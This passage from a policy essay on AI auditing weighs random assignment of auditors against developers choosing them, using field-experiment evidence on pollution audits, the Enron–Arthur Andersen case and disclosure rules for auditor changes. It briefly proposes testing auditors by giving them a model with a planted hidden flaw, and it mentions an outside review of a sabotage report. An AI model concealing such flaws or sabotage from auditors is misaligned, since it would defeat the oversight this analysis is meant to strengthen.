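This dependence can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose the assigned auditor in the opening example also does other testing work for the developer worth $5 million, and has a 10% chance of losing that work if it issues an adverse report. Reporting honestly would then cost the auditor an expected $0.5 million, slightly more than the $0.48 million expected penalty for lying. A regulator that assigns auditors would therefore also have to limit the other services that auditors can sell to the developers they audit.

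Repeat checks are also harder for AI audits. The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same technology. A second team of AI auditors could rerun a test on the same model version, or count how many days outside testers had, but it couldn't determine whether a framework was adequate by repeating a measurement. So paying auditors for accuracy would work only for the factual parts of an audit.

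Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. For AI, a regulator could arrange for a few people at the developer to plant an altered score in the test logs, or to give the auditor a model with a known hidden flaw. An auditor who failed to report it might be careless, unskilled or too friendly with the developer, and the regulator would want to know about any of these problems.

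### The case for letting developers choose

Developers can hire auditors immediately, whereas California won't finish its criteria until 2028 or its registry until 2029. A public body that assigned auditors would also need legal powers, staff and a list of candidates. It would have little precedent to copy, since in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired the auditor directly. The Cato Institute praises the White House accord for letting developers pick auditors without a government licence, which it thinks avoids the usual problems of licensing.

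Speed is a good reason to start by letting developers choose their auditors. Some of the most useful outside reviews so far, such as METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, have been voluntary. Once officials can replace this arrangement, speed no longer justifies keeping it, but developers used to choosing their auditors will probably resist the change.

Supporters can also argue that a developer knows which auditors understand its systems. An assigned auditor might spend the first few months learning what a returning one already knows. Duflo and colleagues partly accept this point, suggesting that assignments could last longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. That would preserve the auditor's knowledge without letting the client choose. Their experiment also suggests that auditors can do good work without being chosen by the client, since some of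 the same firms reported more truthfully when the researchers assigned them than when clients chose them.

Another defence is that auditors need a good reputation, and that in a small industry everyone would hear about a false report. Duflo and colleagues agree that concentrated markets can give auditors better incentives, but add, citing recent American history, that these incentives aren't enough without oversight. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen did lose its enormous reputation, but only after Enron's investors had lost their money.

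Until a regulator can assign auditors, developers could choose their first auditor from a state list but have to keep it for three years unless the regulator agreed to a change. If an auditor left early, both it and the developer would have to explain why in public. American listed companies already follow a similar rule. Within four business days of losing their financial auditor, they must report the change and any recent disagreements. The former auditor must also state whether it agrees with their account. Under such a rule, Vale would have had to explain why it changed firms before the dam collapsed. A developer could still pick a lenient auditor at the start, so the regulator would need to re-inspect some first-year audits.
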